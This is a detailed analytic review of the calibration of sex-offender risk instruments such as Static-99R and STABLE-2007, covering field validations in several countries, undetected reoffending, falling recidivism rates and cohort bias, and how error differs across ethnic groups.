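One of the largest local checks of Static-99R comes from British Columbia, where probation officers score it along with STABLE-2007. STABLE-2007 has 13 items on risk factors that can change, such as impulsivity, sexual preoccupation and cooperation with supervision. Officers rate these largely from interviews, and totals run from 0 to 26. A grid combines the two scores into five risk levels, from I (lowest) to IVb (highest), and each level has a published reoffending rate.

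Morrison, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Field Validity of Static-99R and STABLE-2007*, followed men under supervision in the province for an average of 15 years. Their results come from slides for a June 2026 conference, not a peer-reviewed paper, and the slides give different sample sizes. The title gives 4,511 men, a later slide gives 4,173, and 4,010 had at least one STABLE-2007 assessment. The table shows their five-year results for the combined levels. The last column was calculated from the width of each interval.

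| Level | Expected | Observed | E/O | 95% interval | Recidivists (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.8% | 1.9% | 1.50 | 0.62–3.61 | 5 |
| II | 5.3% | 1.9% | 2.73 | 1.67–4.46 | 16 |
| III | 7.5% | 6.0% | 1.26 | 1.03–1.55 | 90 |
| IVa | 13.6% | 8.4% | 1.62 | 1.28–2.05 | 70 |
| IVb | 26.8% | 14.8% | 1.81 | 1.46–2.25 | 80 |
| Overall | 10.8% | 6.6% | 1.65 | 1.46–1.86 | 267 |

The norms predicted 65% too many recidivists, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The overall interval implies about 267 recidivists, close to 6.6% of 4,010 men (265). E/O is above 1 at every level, and only the lowest level, with about five recidivists, is too uncertain to judge. A rough regression on the five levels gives a calibration intercept of about −0.55 and a slope of about 0.85 (interval roughly 0.7 to 1.0). Most of the error is therefore general overprediction, and there is only weak evidence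 that the predictions are also too spread out.

Static-99R on its own gave a different result in the same data. The observed five- and ten-year rates were very close on average to the 2021 norms, but the norms were too low for the men with the lowest scores and too high for those with the highest. A slope below 1 produces this pattern, and Morrison and colleagues found that B1 was significantly lower in British Columbia than in the samples behind the norms. An overall E/O near 1 would have hidden these errors, including the overstated risk for high-scoring men, whose liberty may depend on the estimate.

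The two methods ranked the men equally well. Harrell's C, a version of the AUC for men followed for different lengths of time, was 0.656 for Static-99R and 0.657 for the combined levels. STABLE-2007 did add some information, since using both total scores raised C to 0.671. But a service that compared the two tables only by ranking would have missed that the Static-99R rates were right on average and the combined rates were 65% too high. The combined levels have separate norms, from a 2017 report by Brankley and colleagues, so the error may come from that table and not from anything unusual about the province.

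Five years earlier, Helmus and colleagues had studied 4,433 men from the same population and found that Static-99R itself predicted too many recidivists. One possible reason for the change is that the table of norms was revised. According to Hanson and colleagues, the 2016 norms overpredicted in five field studies, with an average E/O of 1.88, which led to the lower 2021 norms. But for a score of 2, the new norms are only 18% lower, which would reduce an E/O of 1.88 to about 1.5.

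The longer follow-up may explain more of the better fit. Follow-up in the earlier study averaged 4.5 years, so many men had not been free long enough to be included in a five-year check. The new data cover nearly everyone for five years. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because one slide attributes the five-year norms for Static-99R to the 2017 report and another compares the results with the 2021 norms. If the five-year check used the older table, the new norms can't explain its better fit. The ten-year comparison clearly used the 2021 norms.

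### Offences that never reach the record

All of these checks use recorded offences for both the expected and the observed numbers. If the local police and courts detect the same share of offences as the police and courts did where the norms were collected, undetected offending lowers both numbers equally and the E/O stays near 1. If they detect a smaller share, the E/O rises above 1 even though the local men behave no differently from the men in the norm sample.

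The gap between recorded and actual reoffending matters most where the legal test concerns behaviour rather than arrests. Kelley (2023) points out in *Do Sanctions Affect Undetected Sexual Offending?* that the test under Wisconsin's commitment law, for example, is whether a man is likely to commit sexual violence, whether or not he is caught. Recorded rates can also be too high for this purpose, because they include offences like exhibitionism that many commitment laws don't cover.

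Scurich and John (2019), in *The dark figure of sexual recidivism*, used a simulation to try to estimate the gap between actual and recorded reoffending. They assigned each of 100 imaginary men an average number of new offences, mostly low but sometimes high, and then randomly drew the number he committed. Each offence had a fixed chance of being reported (15%, 35% or 100%), and each report had a fixed chance of leading to a conviction (25%, 50% or 75%). They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared the share of men who reoffended with the share convicted. For a study with a recorded rate of 25% over 25 years, the estimated actual rate ranged from 32% to 90%.

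The model doesn't need a simulation. Lave and colleagues reduce it to one formula, where q is the chance that an offence is both reported and successfully prosecuted:

actual rate = recorded rate / (recorded rate + q × (1 − recorded rate))

This is the same as dividing the recorded odds of reoffending by q. For the 6.6% recorded in British Columbia, the most optimistic of Scurich and John's assumptions (q = 0.75) gives an actual rate of 8.6%, and the most pessimistic (q = 0.0375) gives 65%. The estimated rate depends almost entirely on q, which nobody has measured for these men.

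Lave and colleagues argue that the assumptions push the estimates upwards. Scurich and John calibrated the model to four studies, including one of men from Bridgewater, the Massachusetts hospital, and left out much larger studies that found low rates. In one of those, 5.6% of about 20,000 people released from American prisons had a new arrest for rape or sexual assault within five years. Some of the chosen studies counted charges or arrests, so they already include cases where prosecution failed and don't need a further adjustment for them. Lave and colleagues also expect victims to be more willing to report a man with a known conviction, and prosecutors to be more likely to convict him.

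Their mathematical objection is weaker. The model does give every man the same probability of reoffending, as they say, but only before the simulation draws his individual average. If all the men had the same average, the most pessimistic estimate for the 25-year study would be over 99% instead of 90%.

Abbott (2020), in *Illuminating the dark figure of sexual recidivism*, found support for some of Scurich and John's assumptions but not others, and concluded that their choice of comparison studies invalidated the results. Scurich and John (2025) reply in *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure* that their critics disagree with one another. Abbott considered even a 25% conviction rate too high, while Lave and colleagues considered 75% too low. This is a fair reply to either critic, but the disagreement also confirms how little anyone knows about q.

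They also used their new model to answer the objection that risk falls over time. They let the odds of reoffending drop by 12.3% for each year in the community, a figure from pooled data on 7,225 men, and again matched the model to a recorded 25-year rate. In this version of the model, the men reoffended earlier, but about as many as before had reoffended after 25 years. This makes sense because, if every offence has the same chance of detection, the timing of offences hardly matters to the total.

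Only Kelley's study directly tests whether a first sanction makes later offences easier to detect. Her team studied 200 men whom Wisconsin had committed as sexually violent, and compared their criminal records with the victims they disclosed in questionnaires followed by polygraph tests. Among the 189 men released after their first sanction, offences against 22.6% of victims up to the first arrest had led to an arrest or charge, compared with 36.2% after release. The share did not keep rising after later sanctions.

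Kelley's 36% is the share of offences that end in an arrest or charge, so it already accounts for reported offences that lead to neither. The Bridgewater study counted charges, so Kelley's figure can be used as the whole of q, which gives an actual 25-year rate of about 48%. Scurich and John argue that the figure changes nothing because it is almost the same as their middle assumption of 35%, but their 35% is the share of offences that victims report. Combined with a 25% rate of successful prosecution, it gives an actual 25-year rate of 79%.

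Kelley uses a different correction, based on the chance of catching a man at least once. If each victim has a 31% chance of leading to an arrest or charge, and a recidivist has five victims, the chance of catching him is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A recorded five-year rate of 26% then becomes 31%. But the result depends heavily on the number of victims, and if every recidivist had only one, the corrected rate would be 84%. Kelley warns that her results do not apply to ordinary releases. They probably overstate detection even for high-risk men, because the state had eventually caught everyone in the sample.

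A better estimate would need a way to count men who reoffend but are never caught. The review *Sex Offender Recidivism* describes one possible method, capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from repeated catches. Applied to arrest records, it would estimate the number of undetected offenders from how often known ones are rearrested. Until such estimates exist for the local system, an evaluator can defend a well-calibrated table as a forecast of new charges or convictions, but should report any allowance for undetected offences separately, with the assumed value of q.

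## Finding the cause when rates change over time

When a sound local check shows that a table predicts too many recidivists, reoffending may have become rarer since researchers collected the norms. A single correction can fix the table only if the odds of reoffending have fallen about equally for everyone.

### How far sexual recidivism has fallen

The longest series comes from Canada. *The sexual recidivism drop in Canada* (Lussier, McCuish and colleagues, 2023) pooled 226 sexual recidivism rates from 185 studies. Université Laval's press release on the work, *Sex offenders* (2022), reports a total of 55,944 people and a weighted average rate of 23% for 1940 to 1979, compared with about 7% today. These averages mix long and short follow-up periods. After controlling for follow-up length and for overlap between samples, Lussier and colleagues still found a fall of more than 60% since the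 1970s.

Reviewers who group studies by publication year can easily miss a fall like this, because some studies, like the original Static-99 report, appear decades after most of the men in them left custody. Suppose the five-year rate was 20% for men released in the 1970s and 10% for men released in the 1990s. Studies published in 2005 that draw equally on both groups would average 15%, and studies published in 2015 that still take 40% of their men from the 1970s group would average 14%. The published average would fall by only one percentage point even though the true rate had halved. Lussier and colleagues found that the decline followed the period of data collection and was unrelated to publication year.

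A single average over many older studies can mislead in a similar way. *Predictors of Sexual Offender Recidivism*, a 1996 meta-analysis, found a sexual recidivism rate of 13.4% among 23,393 offenders over four to five years. An evaluator who still used that figure as a base rate would start from a rate nearly twice the current Canadian average.

The fall could also result from changing research methods. Newer studies would report lower rates if they followed men for less time, counted convictions instead of arrests, or sampled ordinary prisons instead of secure hospitals. *Revisiting the sexual recidivism drop in Canada and the United States* (Lussier and McCuish, 2024) tested this on 468 studies with 388,994 people. It used meta-regression, which treats each study's rate as a data point and its methods as predictors. A fall of about 45–60% since the 1970s remained after the analysis accounted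 for setting, follow-up length and the definition of recidivism.

Changes in study methods may explain part of the unadjusted drop in Canadian recidivism rates, but probably not most of it. The adjustment for methods is only as good as the study descriptions, and a label such as "hospital" doesn't show how dangerous the patients were. Leslie Helmus's 2009 thesis found no such trend, but it is weak evidence against a drop because it had few men from before the drop to compare with later ones.

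A table can remain accurate when the base rate falls. If prisons now release more low-scoring men, a smaller share of those released will reoffend even if the rate at each score is unchanged, and the table will correctly predict the lower overall rate. The meta-analyses pool whole groups, so they can't distinguish a change in the mix of scores from a drop in the rate at each score. The Static-99 renorming samples had lower rates at a similar average score, which suggests that rates fell within scores, though those samples also differed in how authorities had selected the men.

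### A model trained on one generation and tested on the next

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model built on one birth cohort works for people born slightly later. The data covered 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children, with an older cohort born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger one born in the mid-1990s. The outcome was any arrest in Illinois between ages 17 and 24. The sample came from the general population, so the results concern arrest and not recidivism.

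The researchers trained their models only on the older cohort. One was a logistic regression with six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 factors and the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients to avoid fitting noise. The models ranked people somewhat less accurately in the younger cohort, where the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the six-factor model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger one.

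The probabilities were much further off. To measure the error, Montana and colleagues regressed the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) on the predicted probability and forced the line through zero. A slope of 0.53 means the true probability is on average about 53% of the predicted one, so the model overpredicts by 89% (1 / 0.53 = 1.89). Unlike the logistic calibration slope, this slope is close to the inverse of the E/O index, with extra weight on people at high predicted risk. The table shows the slopes for the younger cohort and the overprediction calculated from each racial group's slope, but the numbers of people cover both cohorts.

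| Group | People | Slope, 6 factors | Overprediction | Slope, 35 factors | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,057 | 0.53 | 89% | 0.64 | 56% |
| White and other | 242 | 0.45 | 122% | 0.56 | 79% |
| Black | 386 | 0.60 | 67% | 0.70 | 43% |
| Latino | 424 | 0.49 | 104% | 0.62 | 61% |

Fitting the model with ridge regression or random forests instead gave similar results. Within the older cohort, the models were well calibrated for all three racial groups, with slopes from 0.95 to 1.1, so testing for racial bias in calibration on that cohort would have revealed little. Montana and colleagues call the error cohort bias and treat it as separate from racial bias because it appeared in every group.

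Overprediction would matter less for recidivism instruments if it affected only low-risk people. To test whether it did, the researchers added a recent arrest (at 17 or 18) as a predictor and forecast arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, which still means overprediction of 67% and 35%. The bias also persisted among people with very low self-control and among the quarter with the highest predicted risk. Adding criminal history reduced the error but did not remove it, so instruments that rely heavily on criminal history, such as Static-99R, may also overpredict.

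Easier childhoods do not seem to explain the difference between the cohorts. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sorted the same people into three groups by how often police arrested them at each age. About 21% of the older cohort was in the middle group, compared with 8.6% of the younger one. The older cohort's odds of being in the middle group instead of the low one were 3.0 times the younger cohort's. Adjusting for self-control, family welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation raised the ratio to 4.2, so differences in these factors had masked part of the change. Nearly a third of the gap in arrest rates between ages 17 and 24 came from differences within the three groups, almost entirely among the people with the most arrests.

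### Why lowering every prediction alike may not be enough

Suppose 40% of people with some risk factor reoffended in the 1980s, compared with 20% of people without it, and the two groups are the same size. Thirty years later the factor no longer predicts reoffending, and 15% of each group reoffend. Halving every old prediction gives 20% and 10%. The average prediction then matches the observed rate of 15%, so the E/O index for the whole population is 1. But the halved predictions are a third too high for people with the factor and a third too low for everyone else.

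Montana and colleagues looked for this kind of change by refitting the six-factor model to the younger cohort. The intercept fell from −0.770 to −1.696, which lowers the probability of arrest for a person with every predictor at zero from 31.6% to 15.5%. Some coefficients barely moved, such as those for being male (0.651 and 0.615) and for low self-control (0.300 and 0.325). Others changed a great deal. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older cohort (−0.498) but a higher one in the younger (0.453), and the coefficient for a single caregiver rose from 0.162 to 0.675.

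Three of the ten coefficients changed with P values of 0.007 or lower, which chance would rarely produce. But which coefficients change depends on what else is in the model, so no single reversal deserves much weight. Montana and colleagues conclude that adjusting the intercept can't fully correct the bias. The adjustment would still make the expected total match the observed total, which would be a substantial improvement because the intercept fell so much.

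The researchers also used two models, one trained on the older cohort and one on the younger, to identify the riskiest quarter of the younger cohort. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's, compared with about 25% if the rankings had been unrelated. When the researchers applied different types of model to the older cohort, the overlap was between 65% and 98%, and they concluded that social change had damaged the ranking.

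That comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Two models trained on different people will make somewhat different predictions even if nothing in society has changed, because samples differ by chance. The models for the older cohort were all trained on the same people, so the similarity of their predictions doesn't show how large this effect is. Training two models on random halves of the older cohort would have given a fairer baseline.

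The evidence for Static-99R is more reassuring, since Lee and Hanson found a stable B1 (the increase in log odds per point) across routine samples. The predictors that shifted most in Chicago describe a person's family during childhood, and Static-99R has no such items. However, a stable B1 shows only that the total score has kept its predictive strength. One item could become less predictive while another became more so, and B1 might hardly change. Someone with item-level data should therefore compare the expected and observed numbers of recidivists separately for men with and without each major item, as the developers did for age.

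### Less offending, fewer arrests or different men

A fall in recorded reoffending can have several causes, and they leave different traces in other data.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Less offending | Victim surveys and offenders' confidential reports fall along with the records |
| Less detection | Records fall but victim surveys do not, or fewer reported offences lead to a charge |
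| Changed policing | The fall is largest for offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession |
| Treatment | Reoffending falls more among treated men than among similar untreated men |
| An older or lower-risk group | The base rate falls, but the rate at each age and score does not |

In Chicago, both behaviour and policing changed. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same cohorts, which found that the two contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who worked on the Chicago studies, reports in a Vital City essay that drug arrests in the city fell by 90% and disorder arrests by nearly 100% between 1995 and 2020. The younger cohort was also less likely to use guns as adults, which suggests a real change in behaviour. Leaving out drug arrests barely changed the models' overprediction, so drug policing can't be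 the main explanation. That test doesn't rule out an effect from changes in how police handled other minor offences.

Changes in policing can alter relative risks as well as the overall rate. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), who developed a method for estimating offences missing from arrest records, note that the link between offending and arrest can vary with a person's characteristics. If police stop patrolling one neighbourhood heavily, living there becomes a weaker predictor of arrest even if its residents behave as before. A researcher with only arrest records could mistake this for a change in the residents' behaviour.

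For sexual offences, victims' reports and prosecutors' decisions probably affect recorded reoffending more than patrols do. In Lave and colleagues' formula, the recorded odds of reoffending equal the actual odds times q, the chance that an offence leads to a conviction. A fall in the recorded rate from 23% to 7% reduces the recorded odds by about three-quarters. If actual reoffending had stayed the same, q would also have had to fall by about three-quarters, for instance from 40% to 10%. A change that large should be visible in the share of reported offences that end in conviction. A smaller drop in q could still account for part of the decline.

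In Université Laval's account, Lussier favours explanations within the correctional system, such as better knowledge of why people reoffend, closer cooperation with universities, and better-trained staff. Canadian probation officers were once often former teachers, soldiers or retired police officers, but psychologists, criminologists and social workers now do much of this work. He rejects the national sex offender registry as the cause because the decline began more than 20 years before the registry opened in 2004. *Three Generations, Two Solitudes, and One Big Drop* (2023), a short account of the same research project, offers similar hypotheses but describes the causes as unclear.

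Treatment would have needed an implausibly large effect to explain the fall on its own. If it were the only cause, the overall fall would equal the share of men treated multiplied by the reduction in reoffending among them. If 60% of men received treatment, it would have had to cut their reoffending by 75% to lower the overall rate by 45%. An effect that large would have been hard to miss, yet *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Treatment for Sexual Offenders* (2009) still described the effectiveness of treatment as controversial. Another test would be to estimate the fall separately for Canada and the United States. Canada has put more emphasis on treatment and rehabilitation since the 1990s, so an equally large fall in the United States would be evidence against Canadian policy as the main cause.

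Ageing can't explain much of the fall either. Static-99R's age points are based on a decline in recidivism of about 2% per year of age. At that rate, the average man would have to be about 30 years older at release to account for a 45% fall. Static-99R also scores age, so its predictions already fall when the men are older.

The mix of offences may matter more. *Age and Sexual Recidivism*, which reanalysed ten samples with 4,673 offenders, notes that men who abuse only children in their own family have a consistently lower risk than other sexual offenders. If these men now make up a larger share of those convicted, the base rate will fall even if each type of offender behaves as before. Static-99R allows for some of this through its item on unrelated victims. A local service can check the rest by comparing reoffending rates among men with the same score and type of victim who left custody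 in different years.

Even with all these data, it would be unclear whether the decline is a cohort effect or a period effect. Cohort effects affect people born in certain years throughout their lives, while period effects affect everyone at a certain time, whatever their age. Montana and colleagues compared two cohorts at the same ages, so the cohorts differed in both birth year and calendar year. A man born in 1960 and released in 2020 would share the lower risk of other recent releases if the decline is a period effect, but would keep the higher risk of his generation if it is a cohort effect.

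Comparing men of different generations released in the same year also means comparing men of different ages. Because age is always calendar year minus birth year, no data set can separate steady trends in all three without an outside assumption. For Static-99R, the practical choice is to group men by release year and then check whether the errors differ by age. Lussier and colleagues in effect grouped men this way when they used the period of data collection.

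### Risk scores and the idea of a criminal character

In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), an essay for Vital City, Sampson argues against treating a risk score as a measure of a stable propensity to commit crime. He describes two men under pseudonyms: Andre, born in the early 1980s, and Darnell, born in the mid-1990s. They were of the same race and grew up in the same city, in similar families and neighbourhoods, but amid very different levels of violence and policing. By age 20, people in Darnell's cohort had half the arrest rate of people born in the early to mid-1980s. Sampson concludes that a person's chance of arrest depends on when they grow up as well as on who they are.

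His book *Marked by Time* gives a sharper example. At age 20, people with high self-control in the 1980s cohort had the same arrest rate as people with low self-control in the 1990s cohort. Sampson infers that the significance of self-control had changed. But in the six-factor model, its coefficient was almost the same in both cohorts. Low self-control raised the odds of arrest by about as much in the 1990s cohort as in the 1980s cohort, but from a much lower starting point. This is strong evidence against attaching a fixed probability to a trait, but weaker evidence against using the trait to rank people of the same generation.

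Sampson also worries that overprediction can be partly self-fulfilling. Because of an inflated score, a court may deny someone bail or an employer may turn them away. The lost job and broken social ties can then make crime more likely. He calls this cycle the character trap. It would also complicate a calibration check, since some of the reoffending that seemed to confirm the score would result from how people had used it.

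He doesn't want to abandon prediction, and he points out that human judges have biases too. At a minimum, he wants agencies to update their instruments, and he cites New York City as an example. According to Montana and colleagues, the city's Criminal Justice Agency predicted whether defendants would miss court using a 2003 instrument that it didn't update until 2020. A 20-year-old defendant was born around 1983 in the first of those years and around 2000 in the second, a wider gap than between most people in the two Chicago cohorts. An old instrument isn't necessarily miscalibrated, and missed court dates may not follow the same trend as arrests. But an agency that waits 17 years to update its instrument has little protection if rates do change.

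Many of the declines in arrests that Montana and colleagues describe have since levelled off or reversed, so a table corrected to fit the years when arrests were lowest might predict too few arrests in later years instead of too many.

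## Finding the cause when an instrument moves to another population

An instrument's table of expected reoffending rates can overpredict in a new place even if reoffending there has never fallen. The local men may have been selected differently from the men in the sample used to set the norms, or have different offences and criminal records. Local records may leave out offences that the norms count, and some men may leave the country before they can be reconvicted. An item that predicts reoffending in one population may also predict it poorly in another. An evaluator has to tell these causes apart because only some of them are reasons to change the table.

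### Men whom a state has already judged dangerous

California's Sexually Violent Predator Act, in force since 1996, lets the state hold a man in a secure hospital after his prison sentence if it considers him likely to reoffend. *A preliminary analysis of sexual recidivism and predictive validity of the static-99r* covers 335 men held under the act and later released. During about 21 years of follow-up from hospital admission, 8.7% had a new arrest or conviction for a sexual offence. Among the 205 men with a fixed five-year follow-up, the rate was 7.8%.

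These men reoffended less often than either the routine or the high-risk/high-need norms predicted, even though officials had chosen them partly for signs of danger that Static-99R doesn't score. The Bridgewater men, whom Massachusetts had evaluated for commitment some decades earlier, had a five-year rate of 24.7%. An evaluator who knows that a state considered a group dangerous therefore can't tell from that alone whether the norms will overestimate or underestimate the group's reoffending.

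The Californian researchers suggest that the men's age at release and their long stay in hospital may explain the low rates. Static-99R takes off three points from age 60, so a man of 75 gets the same deduction as a man of 60. Courts may also have mainly released men who had fallen ill or done well in treatment, in which case the released men would be safer than the committed group as a whole. The 21-year figure also makes the men look safer than they were, because it is counted from admission and they had little chance to offend in the community while in hospital.

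The scores ranked these men poorly, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.63 for sexual, violent and general reoffending. A narrow range of scores would lower the AUC, but selection can also weaken the link between score and risk. Suppose a state commits a man with 8 points because of his record alone, but commits a man with 2 points only if he has told a therapist that he plans to attack someone. The committed men with 2 points are then far more dangerous than ordinary men with that score, so the difference in risk between low and high scorers shrinks. The published norms are consistent with this explanation, since B1, the increase in log odds per point, is about 0.37 in routine samples but only 0.25 in high-risk ones.

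### Men with mental disorders

In *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) studied 146 adult men whom Swedish courts had sent for psychiatric investigation because they suspected a severe mental disorder. The men were among 857 people convicted in Sweden between 1993 and 1997 of a sexual offence against someone aged 15 or over. The researchers scored the men from old files without knowing who had reoffended, and checked for new convictions up to the end of 2016.

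Of the 100 men with complete data and five years of follow-up, 11 had a new conviction for a sexual offence in that time. Static-99R ranked the men well, with an AUC of 0.79 (interval 0.70 to 0.87), and all 11 recidivists had scored 4 or more. The table below shows how the two sets of norms performed.

| Norms | Expected | Observed | E/O | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 15.75 | 11 | 1.43 | 0.87–2.35 |
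| High-risk/high-need | 20.18 | 11 | 1.83 | 1.18–2.84 |

The routine norms fitted better, even though the high-risk norms were partly meant for men like these. B1 was 0.369 in the Swedish group and 0.368 in the routine norms, which suggests that the whole error was in B0, the term for the base rate. But with 11 recidivists, the true B1 could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.61. The comparison used the 2016 routine norms. The 2021 edition would lower the expected number of recidivists to about 13.5 and the E/O to about 1.2, so much of the apparent overprediction came from the edition and not from the men's disorders.

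Baudin and colleagues modelled their analysis on a Swiss validation by Gonçalves and colleagues, which found a closer fit. In that study, the AUC was 0.81, and there were only about 4% fewer recidivists than the routine norms implied.

### A different mix of offences and criminal records

The table can be wrong when men in the two populations reach the same score in different ways, but a difference in average scores doesn't by itself make it wrong. Sandbukt and colleagues compared Norwegian men released between 2010 and 2014 with 4,644 men from Static-99R's development samples. The Norwegian men had much lighter criminal records. Only 11% had four or more earlier sentencing dates, against 30% in the development samples, and 15% had an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence, against 30%. But more of them had a conviction for a non-contact offence (22% against 14%), and more had a victim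 outside the family (86% against 67%).

The next table turns these percentages into the average number of points that each kind of item added to a man's score.

| Items | Norway | Development samples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and criminal record (four items) | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Type of victim and non-contact offences (four items) | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Age and having lived with a partner | 0.11 | −0.02 |
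| Total | 2.06 | 2.49 |

A man of 30 with a partner and no previous convictions who exposed himself to a stranger scores 4. A man of 38 with a partner also scores 4 if he has an earlier sexual conviction, an earlier violent conviction, four earlier sentencing dates and one unrelated victim whom he knew. The 2021 routine table gives both men a five-year rate of 9.2%. Giving them the same rate is fair only if a point for the type of victim predicts as much recidivism as a point for a criminal record.

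Applying the table to the Norwegian scores of all 858 men gives an expected total of about 52 recidivists in five years, or 6.1%. The researchers observed 29. All 29 reoffended within four and a half years of release, and almost all the men were free for at least that long. The ratio of expected to observed recidivists (E/O) is therefore about 1.8, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.59.

The mix of items probably explains little of that gap. To see which items mattered, the researchers used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and measured how much accuracy it lost when they scrambled each item. The item on unrelated victims added almost nothing to accuracy. Norwegian men averaged 0.19 more points on it than the development samples, but at 0.373 log odds per point, that difference would inflate the predicted odds by only about 7%. The items on earlier non-sexual violence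 and earlier sentencing dates added nothing, but the Norwegian men scored lower on those. With 29 recidivists, any ranking of the items is unstable.

The type of offence may also affect how well the scores rank men. Sandbukt and colleagues cite a Danish study by Susanne Bengtson in which the original Static-99 had moderate accuracy among men who had abused children but poor accuracy among men who had raped someone aged 15 or older. But Static-99R ranked men well in the Swedish psychiatric group, where every man had offended against someone in that older age range. Bengtson's men were a highly selected 7% of those sentenced in Denmark, so how they were selected may explain the poor result better than their offences do.

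### What the local records count

The Norwegian study also counted reoffending more narrowly than the norms do. It counted a man as a recidivist only if he received a new sentence for the correctional service to carry out, in prison or on probation. Static-99R's norms count convictions of any kind and, in about half the samples, charges too. If only 56% of the Norwegian men with a new charge or conviction received such a sentence, the number of recidivists expected from the table would fall from 52 to 29, the number observed.

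A share that low is possible. In 2018, 46% of Norwegian convictions for sexual offences led to a prison sentence, though the share is probably higher for men who have already been in prison. An older Norwegian study that Sandbukt and colleagues cite found a five-year sexual recidivism rate of 8%, which is above the table's prediction of 6.1% for the newer group. The difference between 8% and 3.4% could reflect the outcome used, a real fall in reoffending, or both.

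Another gap in the same records has the opposite effect. The Norwegian prison register leaves out charges that prosecutors dropped or that ended in acquittal, and Static-99R gives points for earlier charges. Some men therefore scored too low, and with complete records the table would have predicted more than 52 recidivists. Correcting only the scores would exaggerate the overprediction, while correcting only the outcome would understate it.

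In a small study, a coding rule that affects a few cases can change the result. Four of the Swedish men committed new sexual offences while still in psychiatric care, and three of the four had at least five years of follow-up after release. Static-99R's coding rules don't count offences before release as recidivism, so Baudin and colleagues treated these as part of the original offence. Counting the three men as recidivists would raise the observed number to as many as 14 and lower the E/O from 1.43 to about 1.1. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will offend, on the ward or outside, has good reason to count them.

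### Men who drop out of the count

The Swedish group had shrunk from 146 men to 100 before the researchers could test the table. They excluded 29 men, all sentenced to psychiatric care, because they had no release date for them. Four of these men were still in hospital, and the hospitals could not find the date for the other 25. Another 17 men were excluded because they had less than five years of follow-up. Only 28 of the 63 men sentenced to psychiatric care remained. Psychotic disorders were less common among the men who remained (18%) than among those excluded (43%).

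These losses matter because the study was meant to show which norms suit men with mental disorders, and most of the men in the final analysis had gone to prison or received probation. Baudin and colleagues accept that the losses may partly explain why the routine norms fitted better. Their result is useful for a Swedish prison that holds men with personality disorders, but it is weaker evidence for a hospital whose patients are mostly psychotic.

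Deportation causes a different error if the researcher counts deported men as non-recidivists. Suppose 60 of 1,000 men would reoffend within five years, and the authorities deport 300 of the 1,000 on release, regardless of risk. Local records can then show only about 42 recidivists. A table that correctly predicts 60 would still get an E/O of 1.43, the same as in the Swedish study.

Deportation hardly affects how well the scores rank people. In this example, only 18 of the 958 men who seem not to have reoffended would have done so if they had stayed, so an AUC of 0.70 would fall to just under 0.70. Deportation can therefore explain why a table overpredicts for a group with many immigrants, but not why the scores fail to rank its members. Baudin and colleagues avoided the problem by ending each man's follow-up when he died or left Sweden. A local service can do the same if its immigration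 authority shares departure dates.

### The same table across ethnic groups

When a table overpredicts for one ethnic group, it helps to check whether it also overpredicts for other groups in the same place. Lee and Hanson (2017), in *Similar Predictive Accuracy of the Static-99R Risk Tool*, compared 789 White, 466 Black and 719 Hispanic men in California. The AUC was above 0.70 in all three groups. Among men with a score of 2, the five-year reoffending rate was between 2.4% and 3.0% in each group, compared with 5.6% in the norms of the time.

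The norms were about twice as high as they should have been for every group. The main cause must be something the groups shared, such as how California polices and supervises these men or how recently it released them. Researchers who studied only Hispanic men could have mistaken an error that affected all the Californian groups for one specific to Hispanic men. The 2021 norms, which draw partly on Californian data, lower the rate for a score of 2 to 4.6%, but that is still at least 50% above the rate Lee and Hanson observed.

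Results from Texas were worse, especially for Latino men. Palo Alto University's *Static-99 and Static-99R May NOT Work for Latino Offenders* summarises a study of 912 White, 411 Black and 588 Latino men. Static-99R's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 for Black men, 0.59 to 0.65 for White men, and 0.56 to 0.58 for Latino men. None of the Latino results were statistically significant. The instrument also did poorly for White men, so part of the problem may be how Texas scored the men or recorded their offences.

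Incomplete criminal records could partly explain why the instruments rank immigrants' risk poorly. A man who arrived five years ago may have convictions abroad that are missing from local files, so he scores the same as a man with no convictions. Sandbukt and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which Static-99 was less accurate for recent immigrants and ethnic minorities, and a German one in which Static-99R did not predict sexual reoffending among immigrants from the Near East and North Africa. In an American sample of 483 Latino men, the scores predicted reoffending among those born in the United States or Puerto Rico but not among other immigrants. Only about nine men (1.9%) reoffended, so the comparison is very uncertain.

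Ahmed, Lee and Helmus (2023) pooled 17 studies of how well Static-99R predicts across ethnic groups. They found no significant difference in how well it ranked Black and White men, and large effects in two samples of Asian men. Accuracy was significantly lower for Indigenous men. It was also significantly lower for Hispanic men in the analysis that assumed a single true effect across all studies, but not in the analysis that let the true effect vary between places. This discrepancy makes sense if the instrument ranks Hispanic men well in California and badly in Texas.

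There is much less evidence about probabilities than about ranking. Ahmed and colleagues found only two studies that supported calibration for Black, White and Hispanic men, and two on Indigenous men with mixed results. They conclude that evaluators should keep using Static-99R with Indigenous and Hispanic men until research identifies something better. That is reasonable for ranking, but courts have little evidence that the estimated recidivism rates are accurate for these groups.

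### Indigenous men in Canada

Indigenous people make up about 4% of Canada's adults but more than 20% of the adults in its correctional system. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, sued the Correctional Service of Canada for using Static-99 and other scales that nobody had adequately tested on Indigenous people. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claims but found that the service had breached its legal duty to use accurate information. The service had known of the concern for years but had not done the research to check it.

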